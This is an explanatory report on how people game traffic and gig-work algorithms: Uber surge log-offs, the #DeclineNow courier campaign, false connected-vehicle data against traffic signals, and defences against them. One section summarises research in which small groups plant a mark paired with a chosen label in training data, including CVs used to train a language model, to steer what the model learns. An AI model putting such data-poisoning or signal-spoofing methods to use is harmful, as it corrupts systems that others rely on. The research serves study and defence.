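The paradox assumes that drivers settle into equilibrium, which real drivers with imperfect information might never do. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, tested this by simulating 248 cars on a network with the same layout. Some drivers relied on their memory of past trips, and others used app-style estimates based on how many cars were on each road at that moment. Whether all, some or none of the drivers used these estimates, trips took roughly 17 to 28 percent longer with the extra road than without it. App-style information also made traffic less stable. When everyone used it, about half the drivers changed route on each trip. The main results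 come from a single combination of road length and traffic density, which the researchers chose because they expected the paradox there. In their earlier work, however, app-style information had produced the paradox even in a case where the new road should have made trips shorter.

### When everyone follows the app

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning rush hour in three Italian cities. They raised the share of drivers following an app from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten, using routes from services including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. The other drivers chose roughly the fastest route, with some random error. In heavy traffic, going from no app users to all app users had these effects:

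| City | Fall in the number of road segments used | Share of CO2 emissions on main roads |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | from 18% to 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | from 10% to 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | from 26% to 34% |

The ranges cover the different services. The main roads make up only about 6 percent of the network. The number of segments in use rose very slightly at low adoption, then began to fall somewhere between 25 and 50 percent adoption.

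Crowding onto fewer roads didn't always increase pollution. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions per vehicle by 19 to 22 percent when everyone used them. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 40 percent of drivers used Google Maps, and with more users they eventually rose to 2.2 percent above the level with no app. With Bing Maps, they were lowest at 20 percent adoption and eventually rose to 9.1 percent above the no-app level. The researchers suggest that the apps moved traffic in Milan onto big roads that had been fairly quiet, while the big roads in Rome were already busy.

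In these simulations, traffic moves onto main roads, whereas residents of Los Angeles and Takoma Park saw it move off them. One possible reason is that the researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic rather than live conditions and would not have routed anyone around a jam that had just formed. For the same reason, the study probably overstates how much a live app would concentrate traffic.

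The mathematical model in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) includes live conditions, but app users can still leave some traffic unable to get through. Suppose that 2,000 cars arrive each hour at a fork between two routes, which can admit 1,500 and 1,000 cars an hour. The first is quicker even when full, so every app user takes it, while the other drivers split evenly. If half the drivers use the app, 1,500 cars an hour choose the quicker route, which can admit them all. If 90 percent do, 1,900 choose it and 400 an hour are left queuing at the entrance, while the other route is nearly empty. The app still favors the quicker route because the model measures travel times from the fork, which leaves out the queue.

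### Will drivers take the longer route?

An app could avoid some of this by sending a few people another way. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) reports that Google's researchers tried this with a small share of Google Maps users in ten US cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, in a test published in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. Koumpouras (2026), in *Google*, puts the share at 2 percent and says that congestion fell for everyone. Such a scheme depends on trust, however, because drivers who notice that the app is slowing them down may stop following it.

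*Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (Brown, Nadendla and Das, 2025) models a driver who learns how far to trust a system's route recommendations. Trust is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the driver combines the system's estimate of travel time with their own. If the system predicts 8 minutes for a route, the driver expects 10, and trust is 0.5, the driver plans on 9. The driver accepts the route if this time is shorter than the average for the alternatives they consider. Otherwise the system can suggest another route, up to three in total. Trust then rises or falls with the driver's choices and how they turn out. The system can't observe trust directly, but it can estimate it from which routes the driver accepts. In simulations, the error in this estimate fell to nearly zero after about forty interactions.

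The benefits were small. The simulation steered only one driver, so total congestion on a two-route network based on Manhattan was less than 0.002 percent lower than when the driver chose alone. That driver's own trip was about 6 percent shorter at full trust and barely shorter at low trust. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how real drivers' trust changes or what happens when thousands of them lose trust at once. Brown and colleagues leave for future work the question of when it would help for the system to be dishonest with drivers, but drivers who found out would have good reason to ignore its advice.

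### Finding a fleet in the traffic

A company that controls many vehicles doesn't have this problem, because its cars go where it sends them. It could gain by coordinating their routes in ways that leave other drivers worse off. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, ask whether a city could infer the fleet's routes from the total traffic on each road. The fleet could be self-driving cars under one controller, or subscribers to a navigation service who all follow its instructions.

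The answer depends on the fleet's goal. Suppose travel time on each of two routes is proportional to its traffic, in the same proportion for both, and a fleet of 30 cars wants to minimise its own total travel time. Adding a fleet car to a route increases the fleet's total by that car's travel time plus a small delay to each fleet car already there. The fleet does best when this increase is the same on both routes, which happens when total traffic plus fleet traffic is the same on both. If the city counts 60 cars on one route and 40 on the other, including the fleet's, the fleet must have 5 cars on the first and 25 on the second, because 60 + 5 = 40 + 25.

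The method fails when a fleet tries to help other drivers. Suppose three routes carry 30, 30 and 40 cars, and the fleet's 30 cars always keep out of other drivers' way. The fleet could have the first route to itself or the second, and the city can't tell which because the totals are the same. A city would most want to catch fleets that give more weight to their own travel time than to other drivers', and Jamróz and Kucharski prove that, under mild assumptions, it can always recover those fleets' routes.

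The proof also assumes that the city knows the fleet's size and exactly what the fleet is trying to achieve. A company gaming the roads would have good reason to keep both secret, so the city might have to make the company disclose them.

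## How do drivers game ride-hailing prices?

Uber and Lyft drivers who log off together to raise fares don't have to give the software false information. Residents who filed false reports on Waze mostly acted alone and achieved little. Ride-hailing drivers can coordinate more easily because they often wait in the same car park and read the same online forums.

### How the software sets a surge fare

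Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, write an Uber fare as

p = p₀ + pₜΔt + pₗΔl + p_surge(D, S).

The first three terms work like a taxi meter, with a fixed fee and charges for the trip's duration Δt and length Δl. The last term is the surge fee, which depends on demand D and supply S. Uber doesn't publish its formula for the fee, so Schröder and colleagues use a simple one. The fee is zero when there are enough drivers. Otherwise, it is the maximum fee multiplied by (D − S)/D, the share of requests that have no driver. With 100 requests, 80 drivers and a maximum of $20, riders pay a surge fee of $4. If 40 of the drivers log off but stay where they are, the fee rises to $12.

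This happens because S counts only drivers who are logged in. Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022) note in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* that platforms also limit how fast prices change, partly because erratic prices annoy riders and partly because drivers need time to reach a busy area. The higher fare therefore lasts briefly after the drivers log back in, and those who are quick can collect it.

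### Log-offs in London, New York and Washington

Mareike Möhlmann and Ola Henfridsson of the University of Warwick and Lior Zalmanson of New York University interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts on the forum UberPeople.net. In one exchange, a driver told the others to "stay logged off until surge". When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week, and added, "Deactivation en masse coming soon." Warwick took this as a plan for a mass switch-off. But "deactivation" is also the usual word for closing a driver's account, so the driver may have been predicting a punishment.

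The researchers also found that drivers avoided UberPOOL, a service in which strangers heading the same way share a car, because they disliked the detours. Some accepted the first passenger and then logged off, and others ignored the requests. One wrote that the requests stopped after two or three days of this, which was presumably meant as a penalty but was what the driver wanted. Most drivers also worked for rivals such as Lyft and took whichever ride came first. *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017) quotes the researchers' names for these habits: "guessing, resisting, switching and gaming".

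The study is good evidence of what drivers told each other, but it didn't measure fares. Zalmanson later described its findings on log-offs modestly, telling ABC News that in 2016 and 2017 his team had found "some incidents" in which drivers tried to create surges by coordinating online and avoiding certain areas.

The best-known case came to light in May 2019 at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. According to WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, 120 to 150 drivers gathered in the airport's waiting area for the evening rush. Several times a night they switched off their apps together for a minute or two, then came back once the fare had risen. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes one driver as saying that the surge reached "$10, $12, sometimes $19". In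 June, drivers showed WJLA how they could raise the fare for a $10 ride to $20, according to Business Insider.

Uber told reporters in May that the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it. It did not answer further questions about the airport, according to Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing*. By June, Uber said it had taken steps against fraud, and that manipulation can be hard to detect at places like airports, where surges are common anyway.

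Several drivers described the practice to reporters on the spot, and a drivers' group, Drive United, did not deny it, so there is little reason to doubt that it happened. The dollar amounts are weaker evidence. They come from the drivers, and even the jump from $10 to $20 doesn't show how much the practice raised the fare, because a landing plane can cause a surge even when every driver stays online.

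### Has anyone measured the effect?

Schröder and colleagues came closest. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, a few weeks after the first airport report, they collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. On the route from Reagan National to Washington's main railway station, the meter part of the fare settled down in the evening as traffic cleared, but the surge fee repeatedly jumped and fell back.

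To see whether passengers were causing the jumps, the researchers compared the surge fee with the number of seats on arriving planes. Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m. they found no apparent correlation, even at the best-matching time lags. They found similar repeated surges in cities including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. They think drivers probably caused those too, but accept that the price patterns alone don't prove it.

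The number of plane seats is only a rough guide to how many people want a car, and Schröder and colleagues had no data on how many drivers were online. The prices in their study fit the drivers' account well, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much a log-off adds to a fare or how much of the increase drivers receive.

### When does logging off pay?

Whether drivers in a log-off are tempted to stay online and take the higher fare depends on how many riders there are. Schröder and colleagues show this with a two-driver game. Suppose the normal fare is $10 and the maximum surge fee is $5. The table gives one driver's average earnings.

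| Average number of riders | Both stay on | Stays on, other logs off | Logs off, other stays on | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 | $9.00 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $12.22 | $9.78 | $13.50 |

In the first row, if both drivers stay on, each has a 60 percent chance of a $10 trip, worth $6 on average. If one logs off, the shortage adds 83 cents to the fare. The driver who stayed on is sure of a rider at $10.83, while the other gets a trip only if a second rider appears, which happens one time in five. If both log off, the fare reaches $15 and each has a 60 percent chance of a trip, worth $9 on average. Both would gain by logging off together, but each does better by staying on whatever the other does, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

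In the second row, logging off pays more whatever the other driver does. When there are almost as many riders as drivers, a driver who logs off will probably still find a passenger afterwards, so the drivers can cooperate without trust or discipline. This may help explain why the drivers at Reagan National timed their log-offs to arriving flights.

But drivers who profit from one surge do not necessarily earn more over an evening. Yu and colleagues model an area where riders and drivers keep arriving at a steady rate. Drivers log off when the price falls below one level and return when it climbs to a higher one. Their return pushes the price down until they log off again, and the cycle repeats. This cycle can be an equilibrium. But in a dense enough market, drivers as a group earn less than they would at a steady price. Some get the peak fare, but many others get a low fare as the price drops,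 and they all spend more time waiting.

The steady price in that comparison is the one that is best for riders and drivers together, taking their waiting into account. A platform that sets prices for its own profit might pay drivers less, and a cycle would then look better by comparison. Yu and colleagues propose a minimum price as the remedy.

### What riders do about it

Drivers gain less from a surge when some riders refuse to pay it. If each extra dollar puts off 4 percent of riders, two drivers who both logged off in the busier case above would share 1.44 riders instead of 1.8 and earn $10.80 each. A driver who stayed on while the other logged off would earn about $12, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Schröder and colleagues find more generally that log-offs are profitable in a narrower range of conditions when riders are more sensitive to price. They suggest that better public transport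 would help by giving riders an alternative.

Schröder and colleagues treat riders' price sensitivity as a number to vary, and Yu and colleagues assume that each rider requests a car if the trip is worth the price plus the wait. Neither group counted how many riders actually waited, took the train or gave up. The evening surges recorded at Reagan National were short, so a patient rider could often have avoided the extra fee, but it is unknown whether many did.

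It has also become harder for riders to judge whether to wait out a surge. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, a 2026 investigation, found that Uber and Lyft quote very different prices to different people for the same trip. A rider who sees a high fare can't easily tell whether the area is short of drivers or the app is quoting that person a higher price.

When drivers log off, riders wait longer and prices rise. In the model by Yu and colleagues, the average time to reach a rider is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of available drivers and α is usually between one-third and one-half. With α at one-half, the wait doubles if three-quarters of the drivers log off. While prices are climbing, even riders willing to pay a lot may not get a car. Those who do get one may pay less on average than they would at the steady price, because many trips happen in the cheap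 part of the cycle.

### The drivers' reasons and the case against them

Drivers at the airport said that Uber was taking 35 to 40 percent of each fare and that they couldn't cover their expenses. Some said they would rather not inflate fares but felt forced to after years of pay cuts. Lyft disputed the complaints about pay and said most of its drivers averaged $20 an hour. Gizmodo cited several studies finding that Uber drivers could earn less than the minimum wage after paying for petrol and wear on their cars.

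Drivers also had grievances beyond money. The Warwick and New York researchers found that commission rates and bonus targets varied from driver to driver without explanation, and that some drivers believed the app withheld rides when they were close to earning a bonus. Drivers could raise problems only by email. Zalmanson said they felt they were "working for a system rather than a company". With no manager to argue with, some tried to change how the system behaved.

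Both companies regard this as fraud and said that drivers who did it could lose their accounts. Drive United replied that drivers were working together within the companies' terms. That defence looks weak, because Uber's rules, as Gizmodo describes them, define any attempt to game its system as fraud.

The riders' case seems stronger than the companies'. A passenger who pays an extra $10 has no say in what Uber pays its drivers. A false surge can also hurt people elsewhere in the city. High prices are supposed to draw drivers to where they are needed, but a false surge would draw them to a car park that is already full.

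### #DeclineNow

In 2019 Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two couriers for DoorDash, the largest food-delivery service in the United States, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. It urged couriers to turn down any order paying less than $7. They believed that when a courier declined an order, the app raised the pay slightly, often by about 25 cents, and offered it to someone else. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) cites a survey in which couriers lost money on nearly a third of orders after basic expenses.

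Sigg and colleagues built a model to find out who gains from such a campaign. One order arrives each minute and takes 30 minutes to deliver. The app offers it to a random idle courier, starting at $4 and adding 25 cents after each refusal. Members of the campaign decline anything below $7, while everyone else accepts any price. An order reaches $7 after 12 refusals, so a member gets it only if all 13 offers go to members. If q is the share of members among idle couriers, the chance of this is q¹³, which is about one in four when q is 90 percent and about one in 8,000 when q is half.

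Non-members take the remaining orders at prices that the members have pushed up. When q is 90 percent, the refusals add an average of $1.14 to what non-members get. Like any strike, the campaign has a free-rider problem, which is worst when couriers are plentiful. The average pay of all couriers always rises in the model, but members do better than non-members only if there are few spare couriers or the campaign is large. Real markets often have many spare workers. Sigg and colleagues cite a large Asian city with 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs. They suggest that members work in shifts, so that fewer compete for the same orders.

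Members do much better when the model has 30 couriers or fewer. They earn $6 an hour more than non-members, because they deliver two orders an hour at $7 each instead of $4. But then there is never more than one idle courier, so the app keeps offering that courier the same order at rising prices until they accept. If the real app doesn't do this, or the customer gives up, the advantage disappears. The model also leaves out any response by DoorDash.

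In *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay?* (McCarty Carino, 2021), Lindsey Cameron, a management professor who had worked as an Uber driver, raised this point. She thought the campaign could work in small areas with few drivers, such as Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, but that DoorDash could bring in new couriers or change the app. The campaign had about 40,000 members by then, according to Bloomberg. That national total is little evidence of whether it had enough members in any one town, and the couriers' pay records that would show whether it worked are not public.

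### Groups that change what a model learns

DoorDash's rule, as the couriers describe it, is fixed. Sigg and colleagues point out that a group has less scope to exploit a fixed rule than a model that learns from its users' data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) study such learning models in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their setup, a fraction α of the people on a platform agree to change their data in the same way, and the platform trains a classifier on their data combined with everyone else's.

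Suppose that members add some harmless mark to their records, such as a particular kind of formatting in a CV, and pair it with the label they want, such as "highly qualified". Let ξ be the share of ordinary records that would carry the mark anyway, and let S(α) be the probability that a record with the mark later gets that label. If the platform trains the best possible classifier on the data, then

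S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ.

If one ordinary record in a thousand carries the mark, a group making up 1 percent of the population succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, since 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 0.901. The guarantee falls to about 80 percent for a group of half a percent, and to almost nothing for a group of a tenth of a percent. The classifier links the mark to whichever label most often goes with it, so even a small group can succeed if its members outnumber the ordinary records that carry the same mark.

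Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag them with skills. Fewer than 100 altered CVs were enough for near-perfect success when members could change both the text and the labels, but it took a few hundred when they could change only the text.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner extend the result to earnings. If a favourable prediction adds β to a person's earnings and the mark costs nothing, members gain at least S(α)β on average, where S(α) is the success rate. With a success rate of 90 percent and a promotion worth $50, the average gain is at least $45.

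Logging off is harder because drivers lose fares while they are offline and a large share of the drivers in one place must take part. The surge formula counts cars, so there is no rare mark to exploit. The theory would apply more directly if a platform trained its prices on past data that included the log-offs, but none of these studies tests that.

A group needs to be organised even when the platform learns from its members' data. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) argue that members should estimate their likely effect before they act, since changing their data may carry risks, and offer methods for making the estimate. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with some members making mistakes, such as using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. In the worst cases, success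 fell from nearly 100 percent to just under 60 percent. A group of 0.25 percent in which 10 percent of members made mistakes did better than a group twice the size in which 40 percent did.

Other groups can get in the way too. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, found that two groups that each succeeded almost every time alone could see their success rates fall to about 25 percent when they acted at once, even if neither meant to interfere with the other. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, prove guarantees for any number of groups, based on the groups' sizes and how well their goals match. Each group can calculate its own guarantee while knowing little about the others. They also cite a finding that training methods designed to protect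 users' privacy can make collective action less effective. All of these experiments used CVs, film ratings, census records or invented data, and none involved drivers.

### Does the old tactic still work in 2026?

Logging off to raise fares only helps drivers if higher fares mean higher pay, and that link has weakened. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom, before and after Uber introduced a new dynamic pricing system. Afterwards, the drivers' pay was lower and less predictable, Uber took a larger share, and drivers waited longer for jobs. The researchers worked with drivers and union organisers, so the 258 may not be typical, but the trip records are much better evidence than anyone had in 2019. In the United States, *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*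 (Chemello, 2026) reports that fares have kept rising without drivers benefiting, which Uber attributes partly to insurance costs.

Worker Info Exchange International, a campaign group, has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, according to *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026). The group says UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021.

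The idea of beating the algorithm together persists. In *Once Upon a Lack of Surge*, an undated story by the group Drivers United, frustrated drivers in an airport car park log off until the surge appears. Tech Times UK's *Migrant Delivery Workers in France Use Multiple Phones* (2026) examined a viral claim that couriers were raising Uber Eats offers to €15 by rejecting low-paying orders, and found nothing in Uber's documentation to confirm it. Neither is evidence that the tactics work, and the price data from Reagan National are now more than seven years old.

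Drivers in the European Union may soon have to guess less about how platforms make decisions. A directive that member states had to write into national law by December 2026 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions, including those on pay. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a million forum posts, which found that drivers most wanted to know the rules for pricing, promotions, routing and trip allocation.

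Wang and Fielbaum simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each using a large language model to make decisions. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to areas where it expected requests or had just missed them. When the models could read the platform's rules, they declined about 25 percent of these offers, down from about 80 percent, so disclosure made the drivers more cooperative, at least when the rules concerned where to wait. Disclosure reduced the platform's profit by 3.7 percent when it based offers on requests it had just missed, but didn't reduce profit when it based them on a forecast. Because each model acted alone and had no memory of earlier decisions, the simulation can't show whether drivers who could read a surge rule would use it to plan a log-off.

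## What can false data from connected vehicles do to a traffic signal?

In simulations, false data from a single connected vehicle has caused long jams, and small groups of drivers have used false data to get green lights while delaying others. Signals that rely on broadcasts from vehicles are vulnerable because a false message can affect them as much as real traffic does. One car has little effect on a busy signal that counts traffic with cameras or road detectors.

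### What a digital certificate proves

A connected vehicle broadcasts its position, speed, heading and acceleration about ten times a second. Nearby cars can use these messages for blind-spot and lane-change warnings, and traffic signals can use them to plan for approaching cars. A detector in the road registers a car only when the car passes over it, but a roadside receiver with a range of 300 metres picks up a car travelling at 35 miles an hour about 19 seconds before it reaches the junction.

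In the American system, each vehicle signs its messages with a digital certificate, which the receiver checks to confirm that they came from a legitimate device. Huang, Wong and colleagues point out in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) that this check can't catch false content sent by such a device.

Some Dutch traffic signals didn't verify who was sending them data. DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020) reports that two security researchers, Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn, made working signals respond to cyclists who weren't there. The signals used data from a smartphone app to detect approaching bicycles. Van Duijn said that more than a hundred signals might have the flaw. The partnership behind the apps took them offline to improve them, and said the flaw could not have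 given conflicting directions a green light at the same time. The researchers only wanted to show that the problem existed and did not try to disrupt traffic.

### One vehicle against I-SIG

Certificates would have addressed the Dutch flaw, but they don't stop a vehicle from sending false data about itself. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues at the University of Michigan assumed that the certificates worked perfectly. They studied I-SIG, a signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation and tested at real junctions in Arizona and California. I-SIG, which is not a learned controller, estimates when each vehicle will arrive and calculates the signal plan with the least total delay.

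In tests without false data, I-SIG cut total delay by 26.6 percent. In the Michigan simulations, false data from one vehicle raised total delay by up to 68.1 percent. If the delay without I-SIG is 100, I-SIG lowers it to 73.4, and false data at that maximum raises it to about 123.4 (73.4 × 1.681), which would leave drivers worse off than without the system.

The result surprised the researchers because I-SIG typically plans for more than 100 vehicles at once. They traced it to how far ahead the system plans. The roadside computer has only a few seconds to make each plan, so by default it looks just two stages ahead (one full signal cycle), which gives one vehicle's data far too much weight. The researchers then tried planning five stages ahead in a simulation of a real junction, based on an hour of traffic they had filmed. The table shows how much one vehicle's false data increased total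 delay.

| Share of vehicles that are connected | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead nearly solves the problem when every vehicle is connected, but makes it much worse when only some are. I-SIG then has to estimate the positions of unconnected cars from the connected cars' reports, so one false message can distort its estimate of many cars. Planning further ahead also lets I-SIG postpone serving some vehicles, and the delay builds up from one decision to the next. In one run, the queue of cars waiting to turn left spilled out of its lane and blocked the whole approach. During the jam, about 22 percent of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

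Chen and colleagues had I-SIG's source code, which an attacker would not have for most commercial signals, so Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who could only observe the signal from outside. Data from 30 simulated hours were enough to build a good imitation of I-SIG. When the imitation ran the signal, total delay was only 1.5 percent higher than under the real system. Using the imitation, the attacker increased total delay by 19 percent with one false vehicle at a time and by 23 percent with up to ten. Both increases are much smaller than Chen and colleagues' worst case. The attacker's lack of source code may be part of the reason, but the two studies also simulated different junctions.

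In both studies the harm is delay. Huang and colleagues note that protective hardware in the signal's cabinet stops false data from turning conflicting lights green together or changing the minimum or maximum length of a green light.

### Drivers who send false data to save time

Drivers might also send false data to shorten their own trips. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, simulated 493 vehicles on Monaco's road network, which has 30 signalised junctions. The signals had been trained with reinforcement learning and got their traffic counts from the vehicles. Thirty randomly chosen vehicles worked together, exaggerating the traffic on their approaches and learning by trial and error how to cut their total waiting time.

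| Average over five runs | Honest reports | With 30 colluding vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders' wait | 15.3 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Other drivers' wait | 25.3 seconds | 40.9 seconds |
| Colluders' trip | 83 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Other drivers' trip | 122 seconds | 138 seconds |

The colluders together saved about 430 seconds of travel time, while the other 463 drivers together lost about 7,500 seconds, or roughly 18 for every second the colluders saved. The loss is approximate because it varied widely between runs.

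As the group grew from 5 vehicles to 30, its total saving rose but each member gained less. One likely reason is that members sometimes reach the same junction needing green lights in different directions. Drivers who cheat a signal each gain more in a small group, so they have good reason to keep the trick to themselves, unlike Uber drivers who log off to raise fares, who need many others to join them. If every driver exaggerated by the same factor, a signal that divides green time in proportion to traffic would give nobody an advantage.

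The simulated conditions favored the colluders. Every vehicle was connected, the signals got all their data from those vehicles, there was no penalty for lying, and the signals' policy never changed.

### Why sabotage and self-interest need different defences

Drivers who lie to save time will stop if lying no longer benefits them. The colluders saved about 14 seconds per trip, worth about 8 cents at $20 an hour. A one in 10,000 chance of a $1,000 fine on each trip costs 10 cents on average, so even rare enforcement could be enough. The simulated trips were short, and drivers could save more time on a long commute, but the fine could also be raised. Cheats have to drive through the junction to benefit, so cameras have repeated chances to record them. Another option is a rule for dividing green time that doesn't reward exaggeration.

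A saboteur wants to cause a jam, so removing the reward for lying doesn't deter them, and a fine does so only if it outweighs what the jam is worth to them. Operators have to limit the damage any one message can do and detect false data quickly. A detector built to catch saboteurs may miss self-interested drivers, because each may add only a little delay.

### Checking messages against roadside sensors

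Chen and colleagues point out that I-SIG's only data about each vehicle came from the vehicle's own messages. False reports to navigation apps are often easier to correct because the app also tracks other drivers' phones. For signals, the researchers suggest using sensors the road authority controls, such as cameras or the detectors already buried at many stop lines.

Shen, Wan and colleagues built such a check for I-SIG in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. Traffic cameras cover only about 100 metres, much less than the range of the vehicles' broadcasts, so the detector uses a standard model of how drivers follow one another to estimate where more distant cars should be. It then gives each vehicle a suspicion score based on the gap between its reported and estimated positions. The detector recalculates the signal plan without each of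 the five most suspicious vehicles in turn, and flags any vehicle whose removal cuts the expected delay by enough.

The researchers tested the detector in simulation on the attacks from the 2018 study. The table shows the share of attacks it caught at two false alarm rates.

| Share of vehicles that are connected | Caught, with 7% false alarms | Caught, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
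| 75% | 100% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| 25% | 95.4% | 69.6% |

When every vehicle was connected, the detector caught every attack with no false alarms. In mixed traffic, its false alarm rate was 7 percent, which is high for a detector that runs each time the signal makes a plan. The signal made 70 to 140 plans in a simulation of just over an hour, so there would be about five to ten false alarms per junction in that time. If attacks were rare, nearly all alarms would be false. Ignoring a vehicle's data for one cycle does little harm to an honest driver, but revoking its certificate is much more serious and would need stronger evidence. Shen and colleagues suggest combining results from several checks to reduce the errors.

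The detector still worked well when camera errors were three times their normal size. It worked almost as well when it had to decide within seconds, although false alarms rose by about 5 percentage points when half the vehicles were connected. A few seconds' delay matters little because the jams in the 2018 study took about 18 minutes to build up. But the test used attacks designed before the detector existed, and an attacker who knew about it might do better.

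### Limiting certificates and changing the policy

Qu and colleagues recommend a strict certification system, because a vehicle with several certificates can pose as several vehicles, which is known as a Sybil attack. They admit that this may conflict with privacy, since it could make drivers easier to track. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) adds a check on movement. When a vehicle passes a roadside unit, the unit checks the path the vehicle reports having taken since the previous unit, and treats it as suspect if fewer than 90 percent of its points are on the road.

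Checking a vehicle's reported path would catch careless fakes. But Chen and colleagues warn that attackers control everything their vehicle reports and can make its path look normal. Limiting certificates also does little against sabotage by a single vehicle. In the study by Huang and colleagues, an attacker with one false vehicle caused most of the delay that an attacker with ten caused.

Qu and colleagues also suggest updating the signals' policy often, so that colluders have to keep relearning it. They estimate that 1,000 rounds of the colluders' training, about a third of the total, could take at least a year in real life. But in their own results, colluders who exaggerated as much as possible, without learning anything about the signals, cut their average wait to about two seconds. New policies would not stop them unless those policies also gave less weight to the vehicles' reports.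 The attacker who imitated I-SIG needed only 30 hours of data, so monthly updates would probably be too slow to stop a similar attacker.

Huang and colleagues mention that adding random variation to the signal's timing would also hinder such an attacker. But it would make the signal less efficient on every day without an attack.

### Repairing the data or falling back on a fixed plan

After a detector flags false data, the signal still has to choose its next light. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a model trained on traffic from several cities to reconstruct the likely traffic from the corrupted data, then pass the result to the unchanged signal controller. In simulations on seven road networks, this cut average travel time by 6.77 percent under attack and by 12.75 percent when sensors failed. The researchers also ran the system for about nine hours with roadside sensors and a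 commercial signal controller. It needed about 38 milliseconds of processing for each one-second decision, which is fast enough to use. The method assumes that a separate detector has already flagged the data, and the researchers did not test that step.

A cheaper option is to switch to a fixed timing plan. In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using real traffic levels. Outside peak hours, learned signals left fewer cars standing than a fixed plan based on Webster's method. False vehicle counts reduced this advantage, and severe enough errors made the learned signals worse than the fixed plan, which was unaffected because it uses no live data. At peak times, neither could cope with the amount of traffic.

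Switching to a fixed plan also limits the harm from false alarms. I-SIG's delay figure is 73.4 in normal use, compared with 100 without it. If false alarms put the signal on its old fixed plan 7 percent of the time, the average delay rises only to about 75.3, far below the 123.4 of the worst attack. The actual increase would be somewhat larger, because the signal would probably stay on the old plan for several cycles after each alarm. Saboteurs could still set off alarms on purpose, but the delay would be no worse than under the old plan.

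### How many signals use this data?

As of 2026, these attacks are mostly a future concern. Stern and Kiani call connected and automated driving "still somewhat speculative" and say that widespread adoption "is not prevalent". In 2019, Roads & Bridges' *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework for the cybersecurity of a traffic control system* said most signals ran on private wired networks and used detectors in the road. Those signals have weaknesses too, and Stern and Kiani cite researchers who found vulnerabilities in more than 40 American cities.

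But roadside equipment is spreading. *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, USDOT's 2024 plan, sets a target of installing it at a quarter of the signalised junctions in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. Georgia already has connected-vehicle technology at more than 1,200 signalised junctions, according to METRO Magazine.

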